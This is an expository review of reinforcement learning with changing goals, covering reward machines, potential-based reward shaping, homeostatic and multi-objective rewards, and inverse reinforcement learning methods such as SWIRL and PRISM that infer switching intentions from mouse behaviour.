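Even a perfectly trained worker can lead to poor performance on the whole task. In a larger building with two coffee machines, one might be 2 steps from the robot and 6 from the office, and the other 3 steps from each. A worker rewarded for getting coffee quickly goes to the nearer machine, so the delivery takes 8 steps instead of 6. Toro Icarte and colleagues found the same problem in a simulated running robot that earned a reward for each lap between two points. A hierarchical learner that treated each point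 as a subgoal ran at full speed until it reached the point, overshot, and completed about 6 laps per episode. A learner that took the whole task into account slowed down before each turn and completed 9. When the task was to run in a straight line past several markers, the hierarchical learner did best, because reaching each marker as fast as possible was close to optimal for the whole task.

### Reward machines

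The learner that completed 9 laps used a reward machine, which is a finite automaton that records the stage of a task and selects the reward accordingly. It consists of a set of working states U, a starting state u₀, a set of final states F, and two rules. The rule δ_u gives the machine's next state from its current state and the events that just occurred, and δ_r gives the reward function for each machine state. A labelling function L identifies which events occurred when the agent moved from s to s′.

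The task "fetch coffee, then take it to the office" needs two working states, "no coffee" and "has coffee", and one final state. Suppose the robot starts in the hall and first goes the wrong way.

| Move | Event | Machine state afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to office | at office | no coffee | 0 |
| Office to hall | none | no coffee | 0 |
| Hall to kitchen | coffee | has coffee | 0 |
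| Kitchen to hall | none | has coffee | 0 |
| Hall to office | at office | finished | 1 |

The robot makes the same move at the beginning and the end, but earns 1 only at the end. No reward function of place and action could do this. If we pair each place with a machine state, we get an ordinary MDP again, called the product of the machine and the environment. Its transition probabilities are

P((s, u), a, (s′, u′)) = P(s, a, s′) if u′ = δ_u(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise

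Here the product has four working pairs that the robot can reach from the hall. With γ = 0.9, their values under the best policy are as follows.

| | Office | Hall | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | 0.73 | 0.81 | – |
| Has coffee | finished | 1 | 0.9 |

In the top row of the table, the robot's best move from the hall is towards the kitchen, and in the bottom row it is towards the office. The robot's goal changes when it picks up the coffee, although one fixed reward function applies to the whole table. The thirsty mouse can also be modelled as a reward machine, with the states "thirsty" and "sated" and no final state, provided that some event marks the return of thirst.

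A reward machine adds only as many states as the task has stages, usually far fewer than a full record of the past would need. It also lets the agent learn more from each step. When the robot enters the office without coffee, it earns nothing, but the reward machine can be used to calculate that the same move would have earned 1 if the robot had been carrying coffee. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the learner one such hypothetical experience for every machine state. In the lap-running task, a standard learning method without these experiences was no better than random after 30 million steps.

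A reward machine needs a detector for each event, and its memory is finite, so it can't, for example, keep an unlimited count of the robot's visits to the hall. Somebody also has to write the machine. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that a program can translate various formal languages into reward machines, but most people would rather give instructions in English.

### Rewards from written instructions

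Qian and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o, to turn written instructions into code for two reward functions. The lower-level reward r_L(s, o, a) scores how the agent carries out subtask o, and covers instructions such as "stay away from the stool when you are carrying an egg". The higher-level reward r_H(o⁻, s, o) scores the agent's choice of o given the previous subtask o⁻, and covers instructions such as "pick up something different from last time". Their method adds both functions to the rewards for completing the task and its subtasks.

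They compared this with a version in which GPT-4o wrote a single "flat" reward that depended only on the current state and action. Each version produced 24 candidate rewards for each of three simulated worlds. The table gives the percentage of trained agents that followed the instruction about subtasks perfectly. For the two versions with written instructions, it counts only agents that also completed the task.

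| Instruction | Task reward only | Flat reward | Two-level reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver all supplies of one type before the next | 20% | 12.5% | 76.9% |
| Alternate between apples and eggs | 0% | 0% | 87.5% |
| Chop the vegetables in a given order | 0% | 10% | 92.9% |

Thirty people who watched videos of two of these worlds also rated the two-level agents higher. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave the two-level agents an average of 4.76 for delivering supplies in the right order and the flat agents 2.42. For chopping, the scores were 4.47 and 1.70.

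Qian and colleagues prove that two-level rewards can express instructions that flat rewards cannot, but the proof depends on what the state includes. A flat reward can't enforce alternation because the state doesn't record which item the robot delivered last. It could if a designer added that fact to the state, so the first two rows partly measure the value of a better state description. The chopping result is more informative because a flat reward could have expressed that instruction, yet only one candidate did. With a flat reward, GPT-4o had to recognise from coordinates whether the agent was chopping an onion, whereas with named subtasks it could refer to "chop onion". All three worlds are simulations, and people chose the subtasks beforehand.

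### Temporary incentives that cancel out

An agent that earns nothing until it finishes a long task may never come across the reward. The obvious remedy is to pay it for getting partway. Suppose a designer gives the coffee robot a bonus of 0.5 each time it enters the kitchen. Starting in the hall, the robot can fetch the coffee and deliver it, for 0.5 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.31. But it can also walk back and forth between the kitchen and the hall forever, for

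0.5 + 0.81 × 0.5 + 0.81² × 0.5 + … = 0.5/0.19 ≈ 2.63

so it never delivers the coffee. Any bonus above 0.19 has this effect.

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a kind of incentive that avoids the problem. The designer gives each state a potential Φ(s), which is a rough guess at how promising it is, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. If the kitchen has a potential of 0.5 and the other places have 0, entering the kitchen earns 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, but leaving it costs 0.5. Discounted by one step, that cost is 0.45, so a round trip earns exactly nothing.

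Designers often want to change the incentive as training goes on, for example because they have a better idea of which states are promising. The original proof assumed that the potential of a state stays the same. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended it to potentials that vary with time, where the added reward is

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

with t and t′ as the times at which the agent arrives in s and s′. To see why this leaves the best policy unchanged, take any course of events s₀, s₁, …, s_T and add up the discounted extra rewards:

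[γΦ(s₁, 1) − Φ(s₀, 0)] + γ[γΦ(s₂, 2) − Φ(s₁, 1)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃, 3) − Φ(s₂, 2)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁, 1) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂, 2). Everything between the two ends cancels, which leaves

γ^T Φ(s_T, T) − Φ(s₀, 0)

If the potential is zero when the task ends, only −Φ(s₀, 0) remains. In a task that never ends, γ^T shrinks the first term to zero if the potentials are bounded. The remaining amount depends on where the agent started, not on what it did, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. The same argument works from any later state. For fixed potentials, *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) gives the new value of each action in s as Q(s, a) − Φ(s), so the order of the actions doesn't change.

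Suppose the kitchen's potential is 0.5 on the robot's first visit and 1 on its second. Over two round trips, the robot makes four moves and receives rewards of 0.45, −0.5, 0.9 and −1. After discounting, they add up to 0.45 − 0.45 + 0.73 − 0.73 = 0.

The cancellation requires the designer to subtract the potential that the kitchen had when the robot arrived. If the designer lowers the kitchen's potential to 0 while the robot is inside and then subtracts 0 when it leaves, the robot keeps the 0.45. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that final states must have zero potential in tasks of finite length. If the hall had a fire exit that ended the task and the designer gave it a potential of 2, the robot would receive 1.8 for walking out, more than the 0.81 it could get for the coffee.

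Designers can't turn every bonus into a potential. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that one group proposed a general method for doing so in 2015, but another later showed that the method can change the best policy. The second group proposed shrinking the added reward to zero by the end of training. The coffee robot could still learn to walk back and forth under that scheme, but it would have a reason to stop once the bonus fell below 0.19.

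The theorem also doesn't guarantee that shaping will help. Toro Icarte and colleagues computed potentials automatically from a reward machine for a version of the coffee task in which the agent fails if it breaks a decoration by stepping on it. With γ = 0.9, the agent earned 0.09 for every step it spent without coffee and 0.9 for breaking a decoration. Breaking a decoration was still no better than wandering around without coffee forever, just as in the original task, because 0.09 per step forever is also worth 0.9 with this discounting. But the agent has to learn that the two are equally good. Shaping helped two of their three learning methods in grid worlds, and it didn't help in tasks with continuous movement.

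A changing potential can also mislead an agent that is still learning. Suppose going left is worth 1 and going right is worth 0.9, and the designer then raises the potential of the current state by 0.3. The true values become 0.7 and 0.6. If the agent has only updated its estimate for going left, it compares 0.7 with the old 0.9 and goes right. It will correct this mistake, but by then the potential may have changed again. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods and finds that the relationship between the speed of such changes and the learner's stability is still unresolved.

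### Needs with a set point

Potential-based shaping keeps temporary incentives from affecting the final behaviour. For an animal or a robot with needs, the designer wants the opposite, because a thirsty agent really should behave differently from a sated one. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, a theory from computational neuroscience, the agent has an internal level h with a set point, and its reward is the fall in the distance D from that set point:

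r = D(h) − D(h′)

Let the set point for water be 10. An agent at level 4 that drinks 3 units moves from a distance of 6 to a distance of 3, so it earns 3. An agent at level 9 that drinks the same amount goes from 1 below the set point to 2 above it, so it earns −1.

This removes the thirsty mouse's incentive to keep drinking salted water, because water that doesn't change the mouse's level earns no reward. The mouse also can't gain by making itself thirsty. If it let its level fall from 10 to 4 and then drank 6 units, it would lose 6 and get back 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. The designer must count the losses, because a mouse that earned rewards for drinking but lost nothing as it dried out could gain by repeating the cycle, like the robot with the kitchen bonus.

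The formula is nearly a shaping reward with Φ = −D, and only a factor of γ in front of D(h′) is missing. That factor is crucial. If the designer included it, the rewards would cancel and add up to D(h₀) whatever the agent did, so it would have no reason to drink. Without it, the total is

D(h₀) − (1 − γ) · [D(h₁) + γD(h₂) + γ²D(h₃) + …]

The agent therefore does best by getting close to the set point soon and staying there. With γ = 1, only its final state would matter.

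When an agent has several needs, a curved measure of distance makes its priorities shift automatically. Let D be the sum of the squared distances for water and food, each with a set point of 10, and let the reward be the reduction in D. At water level 4 and food level 8, a unit of water reduces D from 40 to 29, for a reward of 11, while a unit of food gives a reward of only 3. The agent drinks four units, for rewards of 11, 9, 7 and 5, before food becomes equally attractive. An observer would see it switch from seeking water to seeking food, although the formula for D never changes. The designer still has to choose the set points and decide how many units of hunger are as bad as one unit of thirst.

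### Changing the weights between objectives

Some conflicts don't come from a bodily need with a natural level. A delivery robot has to be both fast and safe, and how much each matters may depend on the day. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, each step gives a separate reward for every objective, and a list of weights w combines them into one number:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

Suppose a robot can take a short route that scores 10 for speed and −4 for safety, or a longer one that scores 6 and −1. If speed has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, the short route is better when w is above 3/7, or about 0.43. As a deadline approaches and w rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the robot switches from the longer route to the short one. Designers can train one policy π(a | s, w) that takes the weights as inputs, so that new weights don't require new training, but somebody still has to supply the weights.

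In *Learning What Matters Now*, Cao, Quan and colleagues (2026) built an agent that sets the weights on its own objectives. Their motivating example is a person in a queue who waits patiently at first, then grows hungry and short of time and talks himself into cutting in. At each step, a neural network reads the last few states and produces a probability distribution over weights. The agent draws eight candidates from this distribution and adopts the candidate w with the highest predicted value w · V(s, w), where V lists the expected return for each objective from state s. Additional training terms keep the weights from becoming extreme without evidence and align them with the returns the agent expects.

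Taken alone, the selection rule favours giving more weight to objectives that the agent expects to do well on. Suppose the agent expects 5 for progress and −3 for hazards under either of two candidate sets of weights. Weights of 0.8 for progress and 0.2 for hazards score 3.4, while weights of 0.2 and 0.8 score −1.4, so the agent picks the weights that make hazards matter less. Cao and colleagues intend something like this, since they want to discourage the agent from caring about objectives that it can't currently achieve. But the robot in the previous section came to prefer a leading question in the same way, because the question made it more likely to adopt the easier goal. The example runs that Cao and colleagues show are more reassuring, because the agent avoids hazards more after new ones appear.

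The agent was tested in a simulated queue and in a maze. In the queue, it could wait or cut in while its energy ran down, and other people might suddenly arrive or the service might slow. In the maze, events cut the remaining time by 30%, added hazards or doubled the energy used by each move. The table compares agents by their average total reward and by how often they completed the task.

| Agent | Queue: reward | Queue: success | Maze: reward | Maze: success |
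|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | −4.2 | 10% | 16.2 | 1% |
| Weights set by a rule for each event | −3.5 | 25% | 10.4 | 0% |
| Weights inferred by the agent | 10.3 | 40% | 30.2 | 59% |
| Trained on total reward alone | 15.0 | 1% | 85.6 | 0% |
| Trained on success alone | −5.6 | 47% | −15.3 | 61% |

The agent that inferred its weights clearly beat those with fixed or rule-based weights, but some of these were weak opponents. In the queue, an agent that acted at random succeeded 17% of the time, more often than the one with fixed weights. The last two rows, which Cao and colleagues report in an appendix, are harder to beat. An agent that earned 1 for success completed both tasks slightly more often than the one with changing weights, so an agent can respond to pressure without any change in what it values. Its total reward was poor because its training didn't reward fairness or saving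 energy. The agent with inferred weights did reasonably well on both measures, but Cao and colleagues don't report an agent trained on a fixed sum of the two, which would be the natural comparison.

The agent in this model is also a naive planner, in the sense used for present bias. It estimates the value of its next state using its current weights, as if they would not change. A queuer who will soon become impatient values waiting as though he would stay patient, so he may wait for several minutes before cutting in.

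### A timetable of preferences

Active inference, another framework from neuroscience, does without a reward function. The agent has a preference distribution P\*(s), which gives a high probability to the states that it wants to be in. It predicts where each plan would take it, in the form of a distribution Q(s), and tries to keep the gap between the two small. This gap, called risk, is

risk = Σ Q(s) · ln(Q(s)/P\*(s))

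The agent also favours plans that would teach it something about its environment. If P\* differs between time steps, the agent's goals change on a schedule. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) call this goal shaping in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*. They compared it with using a single distribution for all steps. They also compared hard goals, which put nearly all the probability on one state, with soft goals, which spread the probability according to distance from the goal.

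Torresan and colleagues trained ten agents of each type for 200 episodes to cross a 3 × 3 grid from one corner to the opposite one in four moves. Of the 256 possible plans, 6 work. With hard goals and a timetable, all ten agents reached the corner in every episode from the eighth onwards. With soft goals and a timetable, they took longer to learn and occasionally failed even later. Without a timetable, performance dropped sharply at around episode 50, and afterwards at least 60% of the agents succeeded in most episodes. These agents eventually found all six routes, while those with a timetable settled on one. The researchers suggest that wider exploration could help if something blocked a route, but they didn't test this.

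Torresan and colleagues trace some of the failures to the risk formula. Suppose an agent's preference distribution gives a probability of 0.9 to being at the goal and 0.1 to being elsewhere. A plan sure to succeed has a risk of 0.11, and one sure to fail has a risk of 2.30. If the agent has hardly tried a plan and thinks it equally likely to succeed or fail, the plan's risk is 0.51. It therefore looks much better than a known failure, even if it would also fail. With a softer preference of 0.6 to 0.4, the untried plan would have a risk of only 0.02, which is lower than the 0.51 for a plan sure to succeed. Risk measures how much two distributions differ, so a preference distribution isn't simply a reward function. Torresan and colleagues nevertheless see the two as closely related, and cite work showing that, under certain conditions, an agent that minimises the full quantity also maximises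 reward.

Unlike a timetable, which changes the goal at fixed times, a reward machine changes it when events occur. A timetable might reward the coffee robot for being in the kitchen at time 1, the hall at time 2 and the office at time 3. If the kitchen door sticks for one step, the robot is still in the hall at time 1. The timetable then rewards it for staying in the hall at time 2 and going to the office at time 3, so it arrives without coffee. A reward machine would have stayed in the state "no coffee" until the door opened.

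## How can changing goals be inferred from behaviour?

The designer of a reward machine knows the robot's goal at each stage, but someone watching a mouse in a maze or a stranger crossing a square sees only behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists uses such as teaching a helicopter advanced manoeuvres from an expert's flying and predicting what pedestrians will do. It connects these uses to psychological research on how people infer each other's goals, called inverse planning.

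### Reading a goal from a path

An observer who knows roughly how people plan can reason backwards with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | path) ∝ P(goal) · P(path | goal)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is how likely the goal seemed beforehand, and the second is how likely someone with that goal is to take that path.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compared people's judgements with models that variously assume the person being watched has one goal throughout, might change goals on the way, or might pass through a subgoal first.

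Suppose a woman is crossing a square with a café on one side and a bank on the other. Each step is towards her goal with probability 0.8 and away from it otherwise, and an observer initially thinks the two goals equally likely. She takes three steps towards the café and then three towards the bank. The table gives the probability that she is now heading for the café, first for an observer who assumes a fixed goal and then for one who allows a 10% chance of a change of goal before each step.

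| Steps so far | Fixed goal | Goal can change |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to the café | 98% | 95% |
| then 1 to the bank | 94% | 61% |
| then 2 to the bank | 80% | 26% |
| then 3 to the bank | 50% | 10% |

Two observers watch a walker who has taken three steps in each of two directions. The first only counts steps, so he can't tell where she is going. The second gives less weight to older steps because the walker's goal may have changed since she took them.

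In *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007) tested several such models in two experiments, one on judgements made during the action and one on judgements made in retrospect. These judgements can differ because later steps are evidence about earlier goals. When the woman first turns towards the bank, the second observer still gives a 61% probability that her goal is the café. Once he has seen the whole path, he should lower his probability for that moment to 24%, since the next two steps suggest that she had already changed her mind.

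A subgoal model can explain the path without a change of mind, because she may have planned to visit the café and then the bank. This explanation works well if she reached the café before turning round, but badly if she turned halfway. The observer also has to infer each stage of her plan, which is in effect inferring the stages of an unknown reward machine, and this adds many more possibilities to consider. A maze with 127 places has 127 possible destinations, but 127 × 126 = 16,002 ways to choose a subgoal and a different final goal.

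### The likelihood of a reward function

The observer in the square had a list of two goals. In IRL the unknown is a whole reward function, which can give any number to each state and action. The usual approach assumes that the agent follows a Boltzmann policy π_r, computed from a reward function r, and looks for the r that makes the agent's actual choices most probable:

maximise Σ log π_r(a_t | s_t)

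The sum, called the log-likelihood, runs over every step of every recorded trajectory. It is never positive, and values closer to zero mean a better fit. The probabilities of the world's responses don't depend on r, so they can't affect which r fits best.

Zhu and colleagues find r with a method that Gabriel Kalweit and his co-authors published in 2020, inverse action-value iteration. Under a Boltzmann policy, the difference between the values of two actions follows from how often the agent takes each:

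Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = log π(a | s) − log π(b | s)

If a mouse turns left at a junction 80% of the time and right 20% of the time, turning left is worth log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 more to it. Part of that difference may come from later rewards. If the best future after a left turn is worth 1 more than the best future after a right turn, and the discount factor γ is 0.9, then later rewards account for 0.9 of the difference and the immediate reward accounts for the remaining 0.49. Doing this for every state and action gives a set of linear equations that a computer can solve directly. Infinitely many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so every method needs a further assumption to pick one.

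Fitting a single fixed reward function to an agent that switches between goals averages those goals together. Suppose a mouse visits a junction with water on the left and its nest on the right. It turns left 90% of the time when it is thirsty and right 90% of the time when it is tired. If it spends half its visits in each condition, it turns left half the time overall, so a model fitted to the pooled visits assigns equal value to both turns, even though the mouse prefers one or the other on every visit. The pooled model also predicts the mouse's choices less accurately, with an average log-likelihood of −0.69 per choice, compared with −0.33 for a model that is given the active goal.

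A single reward function fitted to the behaviour of an agent whose goals change may not reflect those goals equally. Zhu and colleagues simulated an agent that set out across a grid but sometimes gave up and went home after running into a barrier. When they fitted one reward function to its behaviour, the resulting policy mixed the two goals but was closer to the first.

### Methods that allow several goals

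An agent's intention is the hidden label identifying which reward function drives it at a given step. Methods for inferring intentions differ mainly in what the next intention can depend on.

| Type of model | What determines the intention at the next step |
|---|---|
| Clustering | nothing, because it lasts for the whole trajectory |
| Subgoals | whether the agent has reached the current subgoal |
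| Smooth drift | the current mix of goals, plus a small random change |
| Markov switching | the current intention |
| State-dependent switching | the current intention and where the agent is |
| Recurrent switching | a network's summary of everything so far |

Clustering methods, which Zhu and colleagues trace to a 2011 paper by Monica Babes and others, alternate between sorting trajectories into groups and fitting one reward function to each group. This works when each trajectory has a single goal, as in a mixture of commuters and tourists, but fails when the goal changes partway, as when an animal drinks and then goes home. Suppose a mouse makes eight choices that suit thirst and two that suit tiredness. With the junction example's probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the odds in favour of thirst are 9⁶, or about 530,000 to 1, so the method assigns the whole trip to thirst and treats the two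 choices that led home as mistakes.

Other early methods cut each trajectory into segments. Some don't need the number of intentions in advance, since they can add a new one whenever it seems necessary to explain the data. According to Zhu and colleagues, these methods often create redundant intentions and switch rapidly between them. A later version made intentions more persistent, but it needs so much computation that it can be impractical even for moderately sized problems.

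### Smooth drift

*Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) introduces dynamic IRL, a method that lets the reward function vary continuously. The reward function is a weighted mixture of a few goal maps, each of which gives a reward to every place in the environment. As in the smooth model of the thirsty mouse, the weights drift while the maps stay fixed. Each weight equals its previous value plus a random change with mean zero and variance σ², so a small σ makes abrupt changes unlikely. Using maps also reduces how many numbers must be estimated. A separate reward for each of 127 places at each of 20 time steps would take 2,540 numbers, but two maps and their weights take only (127 + 20) × 2 = 294. The method starts from random values, then alternately improves the maps with the weights held fixed and the weights with the maps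 held fixed.

Ashwood and colleagues applied dynamic inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to recordings of mice moving freely for seven hours in a dark labyrinth with 127 junctions and end points. Ten thirsty mice could drink from a port at one end point. Ten others were not thirsty and had no port. For the thirsty mice, the method recovered one reward map that favoured the port and another that favoured the entrance, which led home. The port was the most rewarding place at the start of a trip, but after about six seconds the entrance became more rewarding. For the other mice, the method found a home map and an "explore" map that gave some reward to many places in the maze and very little to the entrance. Dynamic IRL predicted held-out trips far better than two methods with a fixed reward.

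Because all the trips share one set of weights, the method can use only trips with a similar time course. Ashwood and colleagues therefore first ran a clustering algorithm to select about 200 such trips for each group of mice. They say the method needs more than a hundred trips. It also has to solve a planning problem for every time step, which takes a lot of computation for long recordings.

Shared weights can also make sudden changes look gradual. Suppose a mouse always abruptly switches its goal from water to home, after five seconds on half of its trips and after nine seconds on the rest. Between those times, the best-fitting shared weights mix the two goals, although the mouse only ever has one at a time. A smooth curve from dynamic IRL is therefore weak evidence that an animal's goals change gradually within a trip.

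### Markov switching

Zhu and colleagues' method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning, assumes that exactly one reward function is active at each step. Switches follow a Markov chain, so the chance of each reward function being active next depends only on which one is active now. If a thirsty mouse has a 95% chance of staying thirsty from one step to the next, its thirst lasts 20 steps on average. The observer in the square who allowed for a change of goal used the same kind of model, but he already knew the possible goals and the chance of a switch, whereas hierarchical inverse Q-learning has to learn both.

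For the thirsty mice in the labyrinth, Zhu and colleagues found that a model with two intentions gave the best balance between fit and simplicity. Under one intention, a mouse goes straight to the water port, and under the other, it returns to the entrance and stays there. Mice that had started back to the entrance rarely returned for water. The method predicted held-out trips better than dynamic IRL did, so Zhu and colleagues concluded that intentions change in steps.

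Other differences between the two methods confound that comparison of steps with drift. Hierarchical inverse Q-learning estimates when the switches happen on each trip separately, whereas dynamic IRL uses the same weights for all trips. When Zhu and colleagues average their inferred intentions over 200 trips, the probability of thirst also falls gradually. The two methods also solve for the reward differently, and in the simulated grid hierarchical inverse Q-learning outperformed dynamic IRL even when each method had only one intention. A fairer test would give a drifting model separate weights for each trip.

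Other researchers still favour continuous change, at least for some behaviour. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) models an animal's behaviour as a changing mixture of motifs and infers time-varying reward weights from them. Inferring these weights is practical only when the states are discrete, so the paper tests the inferred rewards in discrete environments and not in freely moving animals. *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior* (Jha, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a framework that allows both continuous change and switches between objectives. Mice hunting crickets switched between a few objectives during each trial, while the rewards of mice learning a labyrinth changed as they learned. Switching and continuous change may therefore both occur, on different timescales.

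In a Markov chain, the chance of switching intentions does not depend on how long the current one has lasted. The thirsty mouse above has the same 5% chance of switching after its first step as after its hundredth, however much it has drunk in between. It is also as likely to switch at the water port as in a distant corridor.

### Switches that depend on place and history

Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, address both problems with a method called SWIRL. (An earlier robotics method has the same name. *Show me what you want* (2023) describes that one as learning tasks such as parallel parking from demonstrations.) Ke and colleagues make two changes to the Markov model:

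- The chance of a switch, P(z′ | z, s), depends on the current place s as well as the current intention z.
- The reward and the policy depend on the last L places instead of just the current one.

The first change lets the model learn that drinking ends thirst. Suppose a thirsty mouse has a 60% chance of switching out of thirst at each step at the port and a 1% chance at each step elsewhere. After ten steps in the corridors, the probability that it is still thirsty is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, and one step at the port reduces this to 36%. In a chain with a 5% chance everywhere, the probability would be 60% after the corridors and 57% after the port.

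Letting the reward depend on the previous place matters because the port gave water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse had nothing to gain by staying there. A reward that depends only on the current place cannot make arriving at the port attractive and waiting there unattractive. Ke and colleagues first tested their method on a simulated agent that could drink only once per visit. Of the versions they compared, only the one with both place-dependent switching and a memory of the previous place recovered the true rewards accurately.

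Ke and colleagues then used recordings of the ten thirsty mice, cut into 238 trajectories of 500 steps each. These are much harder to model than the selected trips of about 20 steps that the earlier studies used, because a mouse can go through several cycles of drinking, resting and exploring in a single trajectory. The best-fitting model had intentions that they call water, home and explore. Under the water intention, a mouse gets a high reward for reaching the port from anywhere. Under the explore intention, the reward is 0.7 for arriving at the port, 0.4 for staying there and 1.0 for leaving it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method had no information about where the port was or how often it gave water.

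Visits to the port came near the end of the segments that the method labelled "water", which supports the label. Without place-dependent switching or the memory of the previous place, the method labelled some segments "water" that contained no visit to the port, and it inferred many implausibly quick switches.

Ke and colleagues handle memory by state augmentation, so longer memories take more computation. A model with a memory of two places, including the current one, took 15 to 30 minutes to fit, and one with a memory of four took two to three hours. Models with longer memories predicted held-out behaviour better but divided it into almost the same segments. Even a memory of four places is short for something like fatigue, which builds up over hundreds of steps.

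In a second set of recordings, mice wandered around an empty arena with no reward. The data were 159 sequences of 300 behaviours, such as grooming, sniffing and running. Taking the previous behaviour into account made predictions worse. Ke and colleagues suspect this was because they had merged repeated behaviours when preparing the data, which removed information about how long each one lasted. They also compared the inferred rewards with fluctuations in dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. The correlations were 0.40 and 0.48 for two of the five intentions and between 0.04 and 0.27 for the others. These are modest, but they are more informative than another comparison with behaviour because the method was not given the dopamine data.

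### PRISM: recurrent switching

Sheng and colleagues replace the Markov chain with a small recurrent neural network, which reads a trajectory one step at a time and updates an internal summary as it goes. They call the method the Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model, or PRISM. At each step, the network outputs gate weights f₁, f₂ and so on, which add up to 1 and represent how plausible each intention is in the light of the trajectory so far. PRISM combines them with the probability of the mouse's action under each intention:

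w_k = f_k · π_k(a | s) / Σ_j f_j · π_j(a | s)

The result w_k, called a responsibility, is the probability that intention k produced this action.

Suppose the gate assigns probability 0.9 to thirst and 0.1 to tiredness, and the mouse makes a turn that has probability 0.2 if it is thirsty and 0.8 if it is tired. The products are 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the responsibility of thirst is 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69. After this one unlikely turn, thirst is less certain but still the more likely goal.

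If the gate stayed where it was, a second odd turn would give the same 0.69, because PRISM computes each step's responsibility separately. A Markov model would carry the first turn's evidence forward automatically, but in PRISM the network has to do this by moving the gate. If the gate for thirst drops to 0.6 after the first odd turn, a second one lowers thirst's responsibility to 0.12/0.44, or about 0.27, and the inferred goal becomes tiredness.

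PRISM has to learn the intentions and the reward functions together, although it would need each to work out the other. It does so by expectation-maximisation, a standard method that alternates between guessing the hidden labels and improving the model:

1. Start with an untrained network and a rough guess at each of the K reward functions.
2. Compute the responsibility of each intention for every recorded step.
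3. Train the network so that its gate weights come closer to these responsibilities. For the labyrinth, Sheng and colleagues also penalise rapid changes in the gate.
4. Recompute each reward function by inverse action-value iteration, counting every step in proportion to its responsibility.
5. Return to the second step, and stop when the model no longer improves much.

The fourth step works with fractions of observations. Suppose the mice turned left at a junction eight times and right four times. If thirst has a responsibility of 0.9 for each left turn and 0.2 for each right turn, it is assigned 7.2 left turns and 0.8 right turns. A thirsty mouse therefore turns left 90% of the time, so the value of turning left is log 9, or about 2.2, higher than that of turning right. Tiredness is assigned the remaining 0.8 left turns and 3.2 right turns, so a tired mouse turns right 80% of the time. These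 policies favour one turn more strongly than the previous ones did, so the next round's responsibilities will be closer to 0 or 1.

Sheng and colleagues prove that the network and the reward functions can be updated separately without approximation. With K intentions, computing the responsibilities takes a number of operations proportional to K, compared with K² for a Markov chain. This saving is small with three intentions. It is more useful that researchers don't have to choose the length of the memory. On the labyrinth data, the whole procedure took about 140 rounds and five minutes on a laptop.

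### Results from mice, a simulated agent and a robot arm

Sheng and colleagues used the same 238 labyrinth trajectories as Ke and colleagues. With three intentions, PRISM had a log-likelihood of −0.65 on held-out data, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL. These appear to be per-step averages of natural logarithms. If so, PRISM typically gave the mouse's actual move a probability of about 0.52 and SWIRL about 0.48. A random guess among the four possible moves would give 0.25. The intentions again corresponded to water, home and exploration.

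There are two reasons to be careful with this comparison. First, Sheng and colleagues ran SWIRL with a memory of two places, although Ke and colleagues had obtained better predictions with memories of three and four places. Second, the input to PRISM's gate at each step includes the mouse's action at that step, which is legitimate for working out past intentions but not for prediction.

Suppose two intentions are equally likely, and one leads to a left turn 90% of the time and the other to a right turn 90% of the time. A gate computed without the next turn gives that turn a probability of 0.5, for a log-likelihood of −0.69. A gate computed with the turn as an input can put all its weight on the matching intention and score log 0.9, or −0.11, without predicting anything. Ke and colleagues compute their score by predicting each action from earlier steps only. If the PRISM score uses the gate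 in its usual form, the difference between −0.65 and −0.73 doesn't show that PRISM predicts the mice's actions better.

A simulation with known goals gives a more direct check. Sheng and colleagues generated 1,024 trajectories on a 5 × 5 grid from the agent described earlier, which becomes more likely to abandon its destination with every barrier it hits. They then used the agent's true reward to measure the gap between each recovered policy and the agent's real one, so lower numbers are better.

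| Method | Error for "reach the destination" | Error for "give up" |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 2.40 | 5.60 |
| Hierarchical inverse Q-learning | 2.51 | 6.12 |
| One fixed reward | 2.06 | 6.74 |

PRISM had the lowest error for the goal of giving up, and its inferred intentions followed the agent's mounting frustration, switching sharply after repeated hits. Sheng and colleagues write that PRISM had the lowest error on both goals, but in their table the fixed reward has a lower error for reaching the destination. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that a blurred reward can be close to one goal and far from the other. The Markov method did nearly as well as PRISM, even though the simulation violated the method's central assumption.

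The last test used BridgeData V2, a collection of recordings in which people operate a robot arm by remote control. PRISM works with tables of states and actions, so Sheng and colleagues first had to simplify the recordings. They used a pretrained vision model to describe each video frame, sorted the descriptions into 2,048 groups that served as states, and sorted the arm's movements into 32 actions. With four intentions, PRISM divided the recordings into phases, which Sheng and colleagues named approaching or departing, grasping, carrying and idling. The boundaries between phases were consistent across objects and settings. The researchers compare this to discovering options in reverse.

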